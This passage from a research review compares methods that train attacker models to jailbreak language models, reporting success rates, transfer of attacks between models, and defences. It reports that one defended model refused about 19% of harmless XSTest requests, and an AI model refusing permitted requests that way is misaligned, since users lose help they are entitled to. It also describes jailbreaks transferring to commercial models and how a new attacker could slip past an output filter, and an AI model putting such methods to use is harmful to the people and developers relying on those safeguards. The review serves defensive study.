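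Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their defended model with one from AdvGame, the method introduced in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025). AdvGame updates both models at the same time and can learn from preferences between outputs instead of individual scores. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| | Before training | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | AdvGame |
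|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| Attack success, Do Anything Now | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 10.3% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 81.2% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% | 94.4% |

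With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO matched AdvGame on HarmBench. But 24% to 26% of the "Do Anything Now" prompts, jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online, worked against AdvGRPO's models, compared with 10% against AdvGame's. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest their attacker's narrow range of framings may explain this weakness.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. Bullwinkel and colleagues took AdvGame's results from its own paper rather than training a second target against a more varied attacker with everything else kept the same. AdvGame also differs in its training signal and update schedule. Their comparison includes no measure of how varied AdvGame's attacks were, so its attacker may not have been more varied. The diversity scores described earlier for their own method come from attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, not from those trained alongside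 this target.

AdvGame's model also refused about 19% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, while AdvGRPO's models refused 4% to 6%. Some of AdvGame's advantage on jailbreaks could come from greater caution. Caution cannot explain all of it, because AdvGame's model answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests than the AdvGRPO model trained with the larger attacker.

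The attacker's strength may matter as well as the variety of its attacks. Across three shorter runs, "Do Anything Now" prompts succeeded 22.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started from an attacker without prior training, the average rose to 29.4%. That increase is only slightly larger than the standard deviation, but starting without prior training also led to worse results on the other three jailbreak tests.

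A fair test would train two target models against attackers that succeed equally often but differ in how many styles they use, then compare how often each model is jailbroken and how often it refuses harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose giving the attacker several written strategies, which would be a simple way to create the more varied attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work. Their attacker tended to follow the goal and disguise in its instructions, so varied instructions led to varied attacks.

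### Which attacks work on other models?

If an attack works on several models, a developer can use it to test or tune models that the attacker never trained against. Lee and colleagues developed attacks against Gemma-2b-it, then tried them on ten other models. The REINFORCE attacks succeeded 91% of the time on Mistral-7B but failed completely on the other nine. The two-stage flow attacks succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on all ten.

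REINFORCE's results are all-or-nothing because its prompts were nearly identical, so each model was effectively tested on a single prompt. A varied set is more reliable because some of its prompts may work even if others fail. But narrow attackers can also transfer well if they converge on an idea that works against many models. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a single-turn attacker against GPT-4.1, and it succeeded 61% to 78% of the time against three models it hadn't been trained against, even though this kind of training had led their attackers to favour a few fictional framings.

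How well attacks transfer also depends on the model used to find them. Samvelyan and colleagues searched for attacks on each model with the same method and grid, then sampled four responses to each prompt. Attacks found on Llama 2-chat 7B worked 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, but attacks found on Mistral worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2. Attacks generally transferred better from more resistant models to less resistant ones than the other way round.

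Some of Kwon and colleagues' transfer results contain an apparent printing error. For the target gpt-oss-20B, their table gives Stable-GFlowNet a success rate of 0.51% and 90 unique attacks. That is impossible, because 0.51% of 1,024 prompts is about five. The rates for this model and for Qwen3-4B appear to be fractions printed as percentages, and the table below treats them that way:

| Target | Stable-GFlowNet: success | Unique attacks | Earlier flow method: success | Unique attacks |
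|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 15% | 35 | 11% | 3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 15% | 52 | 32% | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 37 | 3% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 51% | 90 | 31% | 6 |

Stable-GFlowNet found many more distinct attacks on every model, but its attacks did not always succeed more often. Results for Llama3.2-3B varied especially widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 32 points for the earlier method and 17 for Stable-GFlowNet. Song and colleagues' comparison with SEMA, described earlier, is more direct evidence that variety helps attacks transfer.

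Attacks found on a small model may also help defend larger ones. Yun and colleagues tuned nine models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters on prompts that Active Attacks had found against a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On average, the tuned models blocked 97% to 99% of attacks from all the attack methods tested. However, the test attacks also came from attackers trained against the small model, not from attackers trained to exploit the larger models' own weaknesses.

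Adapting an attacker to a new model also takes little compute. Lee and colleagues took the prompts stored from their first training stage, scored them on the new model, kept the ones that worked, and repeated only the second stage. This raised success rates considerably without another long search.

### Use by developers and by attackers

Developers have published little about whether training on varied attacks makes their deployed models safer. Among papers from 2026, the one by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI comes closest to addressing this. They train other models against GPT-Red, whose attacks they describe as novel and diverse. Their examples show that GPT-Red uses several strategies, but not how much that variety improves the models trained against it.

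The research also helps people who want to misuse models. Lee and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter attacker against the freely available Llama-2-7b-chat, and 65% of its prompts then worked on GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. They warn that others could use the method to attack commercial models on a large scale.

Training a model to attack makes it much more effective than just removing its refusals does. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested language models stripped of their safety training as attackers. In single-turn attacks on GPT-4.1, these models succeeded 14% to 26% of the time, compared with 79% or more for the best of the trained attackers.

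Lee and colleagues suggest filtering a deployed model's answers with the classifier used to train the attacker. This should catch most of the attacks they measured, because an attack counted as a success only if that classifier flagged the answer. Someone could still train a new attacker with a different classifier and reward it only for answers that pass the filter.

Kwon and colleagues argue that simple safety tuning is an adequate defence if developers find many attacks before release. But in their own experiments, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.5% to 83% of the time against models tuned on other methods' attacks. Developers also cannot update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

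Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of the attacks they printed and released no new dataset. Lee and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues, and Yun and colleagues published their code, which lets other developers test their own models but also saves attackers much of the work.
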